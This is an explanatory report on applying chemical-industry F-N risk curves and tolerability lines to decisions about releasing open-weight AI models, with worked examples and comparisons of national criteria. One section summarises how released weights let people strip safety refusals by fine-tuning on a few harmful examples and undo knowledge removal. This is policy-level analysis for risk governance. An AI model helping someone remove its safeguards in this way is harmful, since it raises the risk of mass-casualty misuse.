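# Applying societal risk tolerability curves to open-weight AI model releases

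## What an F-N curve is and why it might apply to open-weight AI

An F-N curve is a graph of the accident risk from a hazardous activity. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the expected number of accidents per year that kill N or more people. Regulators and engineers in several countries use these curves for chemical plants, dams and similar hazards. They draw a criterion line on the same graph and judge a risk intolerable if its curve rises above that line at any point.

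An open-weight AI model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The best of these models trail the most capable closed ones by less than a year, and the fear is that one will help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, for instance with a pathogen. A criterion line might help decide when such a model may be released, but no regulator or developer is known to have adopted one for this purpose. The idea therefore has to be pieced together from industrial safety practice and research on AI misuse.

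### Building a curve

Take an invented chemical site where five kinds of accident can kill people.

| Accident | Deaths (n) | Frequency per year, f(n) | Frequency of n or more deaths, F(n) | f(n) × n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02611 | 0.020 |
| Fire | 5 | 0.005 | 0.00611 | 0.025 |
| Explosion inside the plant | 20 | 0.001 | 0.00111 | 0.020 |
| Explosion reaching the road | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 0.010 |
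| Toxic cloud over the town | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.010 |

The F column is easiest to fill from the bottom. Only the toxic cloud kills more than 100 people, so F is 0.00001 for every N from 101 to 1,000. At N = 100 the larger explosion joins it, and F becomes 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00011. Each row going up adds its own frequency to the running total, until F(1) is the frequency of any fatal accident at all, roughly one every 38 years. In symbols:

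$$F(N) = \sum_{n \ge N} f(n)$$

The result is a staircase that falls from left to right and never rises, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 50. F(20) is therefore the frequency of accidents with 20 or more deaths, not exactly 20.

The last column adds up to 0.085 expected deaths per year, or about one death every twelve years on average. British regulators call this figure potential loss of life. It can also be read off the curve, by adding up the height of F at every whole number of deaths:

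$$\sum_{N \ge 1} F(N) = 1(0.02611) + 4(0.00611) + 15(0.00111) + 80(0.00011) + 900(0.00001) = 0.085$$

The two sums agree because an accident that kills 20 people appears in F(1), F(2) and so on up to F(20). The second sum therefore includes its frequency twenty times, once per death. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter in the Dutch university's online engineering textbook, makes the same point with two accidents, one killing 10 people with a probability of 0.01 a year and one killing 100 with a probability of 0.001. The area under that curve is 0.2 deaths per year. (The area has to be computed, not judged by eye. Both axes are normally logarithmic, with each step multiplying by ten, and the area on the page then means nothing.)

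Two sites can have the same expected deaths but different F-N curves. A second site with only one kind of accident, which kills one person and happens 0.085 times a year, would have the same expected deaths as the first. But its curve would stop at N = 1, while the first site's extends to N = 1,000. O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment*, compared the available measures for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain. The comparison found the single figure easier to understand but less informative, since only the curve shows whether common small accidents or rare large ones make up the total.

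The curve can also be used to compare different kinds of hazards. According to TU Delft, the most famous example comes from a project in Tokyo Bay, where petrochemical tanks stood on soft ground in an earthquake zone. The engineers plotted the site's risk alongside that of other engineering works around the world, which convinced a regulator that a serious spill was unlikely enough.

### Individual risk, societal risk and the three regions

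Individual risk is the probability that one particular person dies from a hazard in a year. Societal risk, in O'Donnell's definition, is the relationship between the frequency of harm and the number of people who suffer it. (Public outrage and political fallout are a separate matter, which HSE calls societal concern.)

Societal risk can grow while individual risk stays the same. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the example of a car with a technical fault that has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone, a risk a buyer might well accept. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, the fault causes an expected 0.01 deaths a year. If it sells 10 million, the fault causes an expected 100 deaths a year, though each driver's risk is unchanged. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) gives the general formula in its definitions of risk measures. For a group of equally exposed people,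 expected deaths equal individual risk times the size of the group. An F-N curve also shows whether the deaths happen one at a time, as with the car, or together.

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) divides risks into three regions. The intolerable region is at the top, where HSE would rule out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to allow it. The broadly acceptable region is at the bottom, where risks are comparable to those people treat as trivial in daily life. The tolerable region is between them. "Tolerable" here means that society is willing to live with the risk for the sake of some benefit, provided that somebody is controlling it properly, not that the risk is acceptable.

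For individual risk, HSE treats a chance of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as generally intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is broadly acceptable for both groups. For accidents with many deaths, HSE proposes only one limit, which makes an event killing 50 or more people intolerable if it is likelier than once in 5,000 years. The invented site is within this limit because its F(50) is 0.00011, or about once in 9,000 years.

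Even after passing, an operator must keep any risk in the tolerable region as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces this test to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, under which the owner of a hazard weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble are grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a measure can be compulsory even when they outweigh the benefit. In HSE's two extreme examples, an operator need not spend £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees, but obviously must spend it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

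### What publishing the weights changes

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open-source" because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data and much of the code. Nobody can rebuild the model from scratch without those, but the weights alone are enough to use it or change what it does.

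A company that keeps its model's weights private and sells access over the internet can still control the model after launch. It can update the safety filters, monitor use, cut off a customer or shut the whole system down (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). It gives up all of these controls if it publishes the weights. Sites that host models can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers a significant barrier for casual wrongdoers, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere.

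A developer can therefore open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They cite the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of taking advantage of this. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the full weights came out last.

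HSE tolerates a risk partly because it expects operators to review it from time to time and add controls as they learn more. The owner of a chemical plant can drain a tank that turns out to be more dangerous than the risk assessment assumed. Developers have less control over published weights, because they can warn people about a newly discovered danger but can't recall the copies already downloaded.

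Safeguards do not fill the gap, because anyone who holds the weights can remove them. Some are separate software that screens questions and answers, which anyone running a private copy can leave out. Developers also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but further training (fine-tuning) on examples of compliance can undo this. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples is enough, and that an attacker can get the model to write them. Techniques meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model have worked little better. In some cases, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought the knowledge back.

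Leaving hazardous material out of the training data is up to ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as adding defences afterwards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though a user can still supply the missing documents. Removing a model's refusals also doesn't give it abilities it lacks. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned versions of them as an attacker might, and reported that these did not reach its threshold for high capability. A risk assessment therefore needs to consider the model as a determined outsider could modify it.

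Tse and colleagues sort the many people who can obtain an open-weight model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. They observe that a release reaches all four groups at once and can't be limited to some of them. Most ordinary users could not retrain a large model, but a single competent team can remove the safeguards and post the result for everyone. For now, the hardware needed to run the largest models limits how many people can use them.

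Hardly any of these people want to kill anyone, but as with the car, a small risk per person adds up across many people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 million people hold a model and that each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of using it to cause an attack that kills 10,000. That makes 0.01 attacks a year, or one a century, and 100 expected deaths per year. Spread over 8 billion potential victims, the individual risk is about 1 in 80 million a year, which is eighty times lower than the level HSE treats as broadly acceptable. The model would easily pass a limit on individual risk. On an F-N graph, however, the same release would be plotted at 10,000 deaths and a frequency of 0.01 a year, which is fifty times the frequency at which HSE would call even a 50-death accident intolerable.

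### Why frequency matters, and what the approach needs

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which state what a model must be able to do before extra precautions apply. These thresholds usually come with no estimate of how often harm would follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy zero per cent for quantifying its risk tolerance, because the policy refers to capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks" without attaching a probability to them. Zhang finds that capability tests commonly don't specify the assumed attacker, and without that nobody can say how many such attackers exist.

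This omission matters most for open weights, because a model gets the same score on a capability test whether it is behind a login for fifty vetted laboratories or on ten million hard disks. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter capability thresholds for open releases because they judge misuse to be more probable once the weights are public, but they don't estimate how frequent it would be. Their framework also sorts releases into HSE's three regions, green (broadly acceptable), yellow (tolerable) and red (unacceptable), but without HSE's numbers.

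An F-N line would restore the numbers by requiring whoever approves a release to state how often they expect an event with 1,000 deaths, or 100,000. Others could then dispute the figures. However, HSE warns that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crowd crush, which resemble a chemical explosion far more than an attack planned with an AI model does. HSE also intends its criteria as guidelines, to be used with common sense. So even if the method transfers to AI releases, the existing numbers might not.

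Applying an F-N criterion to a release requires a line showing how often society will tolerate each number of deaths, and a curve of the release's estimated risk to compare with it. Estimating that curve is harder for an AI model than for a chemical plant. Chemical engineers have records of leaking valves and failed tanks, while AI assessors have to estimate what a few malicious people will attempt and whether they will succeed.

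The last is a rule for what counts as one activity. Suppose an accident that kills 50 or more people is expected at a site once in 3,000 years. The site fails HSE's test. If it is divided into two sites with half the risk each, the expected frequency at each is once in 6,000 years and both pass, though the neighbours are no safer. HSE guards against this by assessing together all the chemical units that one company controls at one location, the whole of a pipeline, or a whole railway line that carries dangerous goods. Published weights have no site boundary. The activity might be one version of a model, that version with every modified copy other people make of it, everything a developer has released, or all the open-weight models in the world. A release that passes on the narrowest reading could fail on the widest.

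## How regulators choose the level and the slope of the line

On the logarithmic axes of an F-N graph a criterion line is usually straight, so two numbers are enough to describe it. TU Delft gives the general form:

$$F(N) \le \frac{C}{N^{\alpha}}$$

C is the height of the line at one death. The exponent α sets its slope. If α = 1, an event that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and if α = 2, it must be a hundred times rarer. Some lines also have a cut-off, which is a death toll or frequency at which the line stops or changes direction.

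Regulators can set the line's height, as Britain did, by choosing an anchor point (a death toll and the highest frequency tolerated for it) and drawing a line of the chosen slope through it. The values of F and N at that point then give C = F × N^α.

### The British anchor point

Frank Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed the precursor of these lines in 1967, as a test for where to put nuclear reactors. Farmer plotted the frequency of an accident against the radioactive iodine it would release, rather than deaths, and wanted a release ten times larger to be more than ten times rarer.

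In *Better science does not make decisions easier* (2014), the Dutch risk analyst Ben Ale gives two reasons why officials extended the idea to chemical plants. When analysts plotted each accident separately, the result depended heavily on how they had grouped the accidents beforehand, whereas the running total in an F-N curve was far more stable. Farmer's curve also supplied a precedent, which mattered because governments "do not like to be inventors".

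The British number comes from Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where HSE studied a cluster of industrial installations that could cause a major accident affecting nearby residents. The study led to safety improvements that cut the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year, according to HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). Parliament discussed the Canvey reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

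HSE would have preferred to add up every kind of harm an accident could do, but it had no accepted way to do this, so it took one large accident as a point of reference and compared it with other disasters the country already guarded against. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. The predicted chance of an air crash killing 500 or more people in Britain was also about 1 in 1,000. From these comparisons, which it called rough, HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that society would tolerate for a major disaster it had little choice about, and that 1 in 5,000 was the level to aim for.

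The death toll attached to the 1 in 5,000 frequency has since changed. In 1991 an advisory committee studying the transport of dangerous substances used Canvey as its benchmark and set the limit at 500 deaths. Ten years later, in *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE kept the frequency but lowered the toll to 50. HSE again gave Canvey as the basis and cited the committee's endorsement, but didn't explain the difference where it set out the criterion. One possible reason is that the 2001 criterion applies particularly to accidents "where there is some choice whether to accept the hazard or not", and the 1992 text had suggested that society might reasonably demand a lower order of risk where it could refuse the hazard.

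HSE's 2001 criterion is a single point. With a slope of 1 it becomes a line:

$$C = \frac{50}{5{,}000} = 0.01 \qquad\text{so}\qquad F(N) \le \frac{0.01}{N}$$

The committee's figure of 500 deaths would have given C = 0.1 and a line ten times higher, even though the two official readings, a decade apart, were of the same island.

New nuclear stations faced a stricter test. *Application of Risk Based Strategies to Workers Health and Safety Protection* (Rimington, McQuaid and Trbojevic, 2003) reports that the public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point recommended keeping the chance of an accident killing 100 people below 1 in 100,000 a year. The line 0.01/N would tolerate that accident ten times as often. HSE had earlier suggested 1 in 10,000 a year for a considerable accident anywhere in a programme of reactors, on the grounds that any of them could be the source.

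HSE also treats planned housing near a chemical plant more strictly than housing already there, because refusing permission costs little compared with altering what exists. A regulator looking at an AI model before its release is in a similar position to the planner, at least in one respect: it can still say no. (Whether refusing costs little is another matter, since a release also has benefits.)

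### How much force the British limit has

In practice, HSE has treated "intolerable" societal risk less strictly than the word suggests. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE wrote for inspectors of major chemical sites and has since withdrawn, describes the top region for societal risk as "uncomfortably high". HSE's policy at the time was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. It wanted operators to adopt cheap measures voluntarily, and expected larger improvements when old plant reached the end of its life. HSE once estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded the criterion of 50 people harmed once in 5,000 years.

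Officials showed this restraint partly because they did not trust the calculations enough to decide by them alone. Rimington and colleagues write that, in the British view, a risk estimate is the product of a particular model and its assumptions, useful for ranking dangers and for showing which changes to an installation would make it much safer. John Rimington had been HSE's director general and had chaired the group behind its nuclear document. He and his colleagues also consider it a political matter whether to tolerate an imposed risk. The regulator publishes and defends its criteria, but a government may refuse a hazard that meets them or, for some wider interest such as a diverse electricity supply, accept one that does not.

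The 1991 transport committee also found that a limit that suits one port can't simply be applied to a whole country. The same problem arises for anything that exists in many copies. The committee divided the risk at Canvey by the tonnes of dangerous substances handled there, then multiplied by the tonnage handled in all of Britain. This gave a higher line for the national total, which the committee called a "national scrutiny level". A national risk near this level would be comparable, tonne for tonne, to Canvey's, and would merit special study, but the committee could not decide whether a risk above it would be intolerable. It also drew a "negligible" line a thousand times below the Canvey limit, with the same slope.

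### The Dutch line

The Netherlands chose a different slope as well as a different level. For an individual industrial site, TU Delft gives the Dutch criterion as

$$F(N) \le \frac{10^{-3}}{N^{2}}$$

An accident killing 10 or more people may therefore happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and one killing 100 or more no more than once in 10 million years.

TU Delft shows how a national limit on deaths can lead to this formula. In the 1980s and 1990s a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences, known as TAW, developed a rule for judging a whole activity, such as all the country's chemical plants together:

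$$E + k\sigma \le 100\beta$$

E is the expected number of deaths per year, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the number of deaths varies from year to year. The factor k sets how heavily this variation counts, and TAW proposed setting it to 3. The "policy factor" β is larger for activities that people choose and benefit from. On TAW's scale, it is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car, and 0.01 for living near a factory.

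Suppose that the country has M independent sites and that each has a small yearly probability p of an accident killing N people. The standard deviation of the national toll is then about N√(Mp). For rare, large accidents this is much bigger than the expected toll, MpN, so the expected toll can be dropped. What remains is

$$kN\sqrt{Mp} \le 100\beta \qquad\text{or}\qquad p \le \left(\frac{100\beta}{k\sqrt{M}}\right)^{2}\frac{1}{N^{2}}$$

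The slope of 2 comes from squaring the standard deviation. The bracket is C, and with k = 3, M = 1,000 sites and β = 0.03 it equals 0.001, the Dutch value. The limit for each site also depends on the number of sites. If that number doubles, C halves.

The derivation reproduces the Dutch number only because β is 0.03. TAW's own figure for a factory, 0.01, would make C nine times smaller. Officials may also have arrived at the number another way. *How safe is safe enough?*, a doctoral thesis on Dutch safety policy (Jongejan, 2008), traces the stringency of the original criteria to a weighing of costs, which would fall mainly on the state, against the benefits of reducing the risk.

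The line was a reference value, not a legally binding limit. A local authority that let a site exceed it had to give reasons. Staying below the line did not guarantee permission, because the authority still had to justify the risk. Schiphol airport was allowed to exceed the criterion for industrial sites because meeting it would have cost too much.

Jongejan objects to giving every site the same line. A small depot and a huge refinery get the same allowance, although the refinery produces far more and each further reduction in its risk may cost much more. Ideally the country would set a national limit and share it out according to what risk reduction costs at each site. Because these costs are hard to find out, Jongejan suggests sharing it by the quantity of hazardous material instead. In a worked example for road transport, the national line is 1.5/N² and one route carries 36 per cent of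 the dangerous goods, adjusted for how hazardous each one is, so that route's line would be 0.54/N². The existing transport criterion was 0.01/N² for every kilometre of every route, whatever it carried.

### Hong Kong, dams and American reactors

Hong Kong's government uses an F-N line as a planning guideline for hazardous installations and for new construction near them. Its upper limit is 0.001/N, which has the same slope as the British limit but is a tenth of its level. At 1,000 deaths, the line drops vertically to a frequency of one in a billion years, to rule out the largest disasters almost regardless of how unlikely they are.

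The 2003 guideline for existing dams from the Australian National Committee on Large Dams, a professional body, also follows 0.001/N, but only up to 100 deaths, where the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year. Above 100 deaths, the limit stays at that frequency, because engineers can't credibly show that an old dam is safer than that, however many people live below it. For an accident killing 10,000 people, the Hong Kong limit is 10,000 times stricter than the Australian one.

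| Criterion | Formula | Limit at 10 deaths | Limit at 100 deaths | Limit at 1,000 deaths | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, extended at α = 1 | 0.01/N | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Guideline of the safety regulator |
| Netherlands, industrial site (before 2024) | 0.001/N² | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | Reference value, with reasons required |
| Hong Kong | 0.001/N, vertical at 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | Government planning guideline |
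| Australia, existing dams | 0.001/N, flat from 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Guideline of a professional body |

In a 1986 policy statement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set safety goals relative to the risks people already face, rather than using an F-N line. For an average person living within a mile of a reactor, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes. Americans had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal comes to about 1 in 2 million a year.

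The Commission chose 0.1 per cent because it thought so small an addition would give neighbours no cause for special concern. The goals guide its rules, but a plant does not have to meet them to get a licence. They also limit only individual risk, not the number of neighbours who might die in the same accident.

A stricter limit does not always make a country safer. The Dutch limit at 1,000 deaths is 10,000 times lower than the British one, yet *Tolerable or Acceptable* (Ale, 2005) found that land use and the remaining risk were very similar in the two countries. Ale warns that the same number can mean different things under different laws. The British limit marks the edge of what is tolerable, with a duty to reduce risk further where practicable, while Dutch authorities could exceed theirs if they gave reasons. Germany set required distances using prescribed reference accidents instead of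 estimating accident frequencies, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*. The reference accidents excluded the largest ones, such as the collapse of a tank.

### What a change of slope does

To show the effect of the slope with the level held fixed, the next table compares two lines through the British anchor of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years. C is 50/5,000, or 0.01, when α = 1, and 50²/5,000, or 0.5, when α = 2.

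| Deaths (N) | Highest tolerated frequency at α = 1 | Highest tolerated frequency at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | once in 1,000 years | once in 200 years |
| 50 | once in 5,000 years | once in 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | once in 100,000 years | once in 2 million years |
| 100,000 | once in 10 million years | once in 20 billion years |

The steeper line is more lenient below the anchor's death toll and stricter above it. At 100,000 deaths the two limits differ by a factor of 2,000, and the limit at α = 2 is less than one such event in the age of the universe. The result depends more on the slope the further an event lies from the anchor, and a pandemic lies far from an anchor at 50 deaths.

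The hypothetical chemical site from the first section, which met the single British criterion, exceeds both lines. At α = 1 it is over the limit for accidents with 1, 5, 20 and 100 deaths, and exactly on the line at 1,000. At α = 2 its small accidents all pass, but it is at about twice the limit at 100 deaths and twenty times the limit at 1,000. The owner would therefore deal with the leaks and fires first under α = 1, and with the toxic cloud and the explosion that reaches the road first under α = 2.

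The two slopes also divide expected deaths differently across accident sizes. If a site's F-N curve ran exactly along the line, its expected deaths per year would be divided as follows.

| Size of accident | Expected deaths per year at α = 1 | Expected deaths per year at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 99 deaths | 0.023 | 0.09 |
| 100 to 999 deaths | 0.023 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 deaths | 0.023 | 0.0009 |
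| 10,000 to 99,999 deaths | 0.023 | 0.00009 |

At α = 1, accidents in each row kill ten times as many people as those in the row above but happen a tenth as often, so every row adds the same number of expected deaths, C × ln 10, or 0.01 × 2.303. At α = 2, accidents in each row happen a hundredth as often as those in the row above, so each row adds a tenth as many expected deaths. Accidents that kill 1,000 or more then account for only about 1 per cent of the expected deaths from accidents that kill ten or more.

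TU Delft therefore calls a line with α = 1 risk neutral and one with α = 2 risk averse. This risk aversion is also called scale aversion, because it treats one event with many deaths as worse than the same number of deaths in separate events. At α = 2, an accident's weight rises with the square of its death toll, so one accident with 100 deaths weighs as much as 100 accidents with ten deaths each, even though the smaller accidents would kill 1,000 people in total. A regulator who uses that weighting will sometimes spend money on preventing a rare disaster when the same money could have saved more lives elsewhere.

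With the slope-1 line, each further row of the table adds another 0.023 expected deaths, so the total has no upper limit unless someone decides how large an accident can be.

### Reasons for making the line steep

The most common argument is that a disaster does harm beyond its deaths. An accident at one liquefied gas station would worry people near such stations all over the Netherlands. Jongejan counts this anxiety as a real loss of welfare, which the station's owner and immediate neighbours have no reason to consider. Dutch policy used the number of deaths partly as a stand-in for social disruption and trauma. Rimington and colleagues mention media attention, public indignation and the expense of government intervention after events such as railway accidents. They also say the most controversial form of risk aversion is the idea that society is especially averse to deaths in major accidents,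 and they think its cost can't be estimated precisely.

The limits of insurance are another reason to give large disasters some extra weight. If people could insure fully at a fair price, a rare large loss would be no worse for them than frequent small losses with the same average. But insurers can't easily spread the cost of a flood that covers half a province, because all the claims arrive together. Jongejan argues that where full insurance is unavailable, the cost of bearing a risk typically exceeds the expected loss. This argument doesn't imply any particular exponent.

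Ale uses utility theory, the branch of economics that studies choices between uncertain outcomes, to argue that as consequences grow, probability has to fall more than proportionally for the overall value to stay the same. Jongejan, following work by Tim Bedford, disputes this use of the theory. A person who is risk averse in the economist's sense dislikes uncertainty about the total and would accept a worse average to avoid it. The exponent α instead measures how much worse a single accident becomes as its death toll rises. A person can think a disaster with 1,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 separate deaths without minding uncertainty. Jongejan also doubts that F-N lines can be reconciled with utility theory in general, but finds them useful as a rough way of balancing risk against cost.

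Those who accept scale aversion disagree widely about how strong it should be. According to Rimington and colleagues, Britain's railways voluntarily multiplied the value of preventing a death by 2.5 when the investment would prevent a multiple-death accident. The multiplier is the same however many people the accident would kill. At α = 2, the weight per death keeps rising with the size of the accident, so each death in a 1,000-death accident counts 100 times as much as each death in a ten-death accident. A slope of about 1.2 would match the railways' multiplier for a 100-death accident, giving each death 2.5 times the weight of a death in a single-death accident.

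Practice is inconsistent even within the Netherlands. The cost-benefit studies behind Dutch flood defences value every death equally, so α is in effect 1, while the industrial line used 2. In Jongejan's example, if one death is worth €1 million, then 100 deaths in one accident are worth €100 million under the flood method and €10 billion if the value rises with the square of the number of deaths. The aversion to large death tolls was therefore applied to factories, although floods are more likely to kill thousands of people in the Netherlands. Jongejan considers replacing the industrial line with expected deaths. The objection is that the expected number of deaths from very rare accidents is typically negligible and would probably fail to capture the anxiety that a large accident causes.

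### Whether people are averse to large accidents

All this assumes that the public does mind one large accident more than many small ones. The survey evidence for that is weak.

Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes studied how much people valued safety on the London Underground in the 1990s and found little support for a premium on preventing accidents with many deaths. People did value preventing a death on the Underground about 50 per cent more than preventing one on the roads, apparently because passengers have no control over a train. Christoph Rheinberger reported experiments in 2010 in which members of the public and hazard experts chose between risks involving up to 100 deaths. Neither group was averse to the larger accidents.

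People may care more about how someone dies than about how many die at the same time. The British studies collected in *Valuation of health and safety benefits* start from the well-known finding that people fear some causes of death much more than others. HSE's nuclear inspectors allowed for this by doubling the value of precautions against radiation. If people especially dread one cause, such as a deliberately released disease, regulators have a reason to lower the whole line, because the dread applies to a single victim as much as to a thousand. They have a reason to change the slope only if people are averse to large numbers of deaths at once, whatever the cause.

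The survey results may not apply to an event that closes hospitals and borders, because respondents were weighing accidents with at most 100 or so deaths. The surveys also asked only how people valued lives, and so didn't measure the other consequences that Jongejan and Rimington have in mind, such as panic and the expense of the government's response. Those consequences are real, but a regulator who relies on them should try to estimate them, and no one has shown that they grow with the square of the death toll.

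### The retreat in Britain and the Netherlands

British officials had never built much aversion to large accidents into their line. The 1991 transport committee deliberately made no adjustment for large death tolls and used a slope of 1. HSE's inspectors had a rapid screening tool for chemical sites that gave large accidents extra weight, but HSE guidance, later withdrawn, told them to rely on expected deaths instead. HSE said recent research had questioned "explicit mathematic scale aversion". The tool continued to produce both the weighted figure and the expected deaths.

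To judge a site by expected deaths, inspectors needed a limit in the same unit, and HSE derived one from its anchor point by assuming a slope of 1. It gave the result as 75,000, which makes sense only if the unit is millionths of a death per year. The limit is then 0.075 deaths a year. The line 0.01/N produces exactly this total if it stops at 1,000 deaths:

$$0.01\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{1{,}000}\right) = 0.075$$

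Stopping at 100,000 deaths would have raised the upper limit to 0.12. The lower boundary, below which the risk is broadly acceptable, was supposed to be a hundred times smaller than the upper limit, but HSE's figure of 520 is about 144 times smaller. A line that stopped at 100 deaths would account for the difference. Switching to expected deaths therefore removed the argument about aversion, but regulators still have to choose the largest accident to count, and that choice is less visible. The number of people living near a chemical plant suggests where to stop, but there is no similarly convenient guide for an AI model that could help to start an epidemic.

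HSE still considered large accidents. Its *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes advice from HSE's solicitor that inspectors should take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go" when deciding whether the cost of a safety measure is grossly disproportionate. This leaves aversion to large accidents as a matter of judgement, without an exponent. HSE also consulted on considering societal risk more explicitly around major-hazard sites. Respondents raised enough questions about how to estimate it that a technical advisory group took them up, and HSE's *Societal Risk* sets out the issues to be resolved before any such system could begin.

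The Dutch change was larger, because it affected a line that authorities used routinely. Since the Environment and Planning Act came into force on 1 January 2024, planning around hazardous sites has relied on mapped "attention areas", where a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could endanger people even indoors. The boundaries depend on how far the effects of an accident would reach. An authority that allows building inside an attention area has to consider protective measures, such as stronger walls and windows or ventilation that can be shut off, but in most cases it no longer has to calculate an F-N curve.

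The Dutch limit on individual risk, 1 in a million a year for homes and other vulnerable buildings, remains binding. Inside an attention area, an authority is still legally required to consider group risk, the chance that an accident kills ten or more people. The authority may calculate the curve and compare it with the old line if it finds that helpful.

Published weights have no site to map, however, so for them the Dutch replacement is less useful than the line it replaced.

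## Whether an F-N line gives consistent verdicts

A hazard fails the F-N test if its curve rises above the line anywhere, whatever slope and level regulators choose for the line. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997), Evans and Verlander argue that this test gives inconsistent verdicts and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. They would instead minimise the average harm from accidents.

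### The worst point on the curve

Suppose an analyst divides the height of the curve, F(n), by the height of the line, C(n), at every death toll n. The hazard passes if the largest of these ratios is no more than 1:

$$v = \max_{n} \frac{F(n)}{C(n)} \le 1$$

Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, treat v as a measure of how intolerable a hazard is. If v = 2, the line would have to be twice as high for the hazard to pass. An engineer who picks the design with the lowest v is following a minimax rule, under which the best design is the one whose worst feature is least bad, and the rest of the curve doesn't affect the choice.

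To see why that matters, take the line C(n) = 1/n, which is a hundred times more lenient than the British one but easy to calculate with. An imaginary dam can fail in only one way, which kills 100 people and happens once a century on average. Its curve is flat at 0.01 and meets the line at 100 deaths, so v = 1. An imaginary railway has accidents of every size up to 100 deaths, and its curve runs exactly along the line, so v is again 1. Their expected deaths per year are very different:

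$$\text{dam: } 0.01 \times 100 = 1 \qquad \text{railway: } 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{100} \approx 5.2$$

The railway has a 100-death accident exactly as often as the dam does. It also has about 99 smaller accidents a century, which kill about 420 people in total. So the railway is worse than the dam whatever one thinks about large accidents, yet the two get the same score.

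The test can also rank the dam and the railway in the wrong order. If the dam fails 10 per cent more often, it has 1.1 expected deaths a year and v = 1.1, so it is intolerable, while the railway still passes with 5.2 expected deaths a year. A line with a slope of 1 isn't supposed to reflect any aversion to large accidents, though a regulator with a strong aversion to them might defend this ranking because the dam now has slightly more of them.

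The possible discrepancy grows with the length of the curve. In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj makes the same comparison with a line of 0.01/N and finds that two hazards that both just pass can differ 7.5-fold in expected deaths if one of their curves follows the line up to 1,000 deaths.

Høj also notes that the test works well when every accident at a site kills the same number of people, because all such sites that just touch a slope-1 line have the same expected deaths. Problems arise when a hazard can cause accidents of many sizes.

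### Two failures that add up to a pass

Evans and Verlander consider the inconsistency more serious. If a regulator finds two systems tolerable separately, it should find them tolerable together, and if it finds both intolerable separately, it should find them intolerable together. Two systems each exactly at the limit should be exactly at the limit together.

The limit for the pair must be the sum of the separate limits. If two railways each have a curve of 1/n, their joint curve is 2/n, and the pair is just tolerable only if the joint limit line is also 2/n.

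Evans and Høj give an example in which this fails. It has two systems, here called a depot and a terminal. The depot has an accident with 10 deaths 0.1 times a year, and the terminal has an accident with 100 deaths 0.01 times a year.

| | Line | F(10) ÷ limit | F(100) ÷ limit | v | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 1/n | 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Terminal | 1/n | 0.01 ÷ 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.01 ÷ 0.01 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
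| Both together | 2/n | 0.11 ÷ 0.2 = 0.55 | 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5 | 0.55 | 2 |

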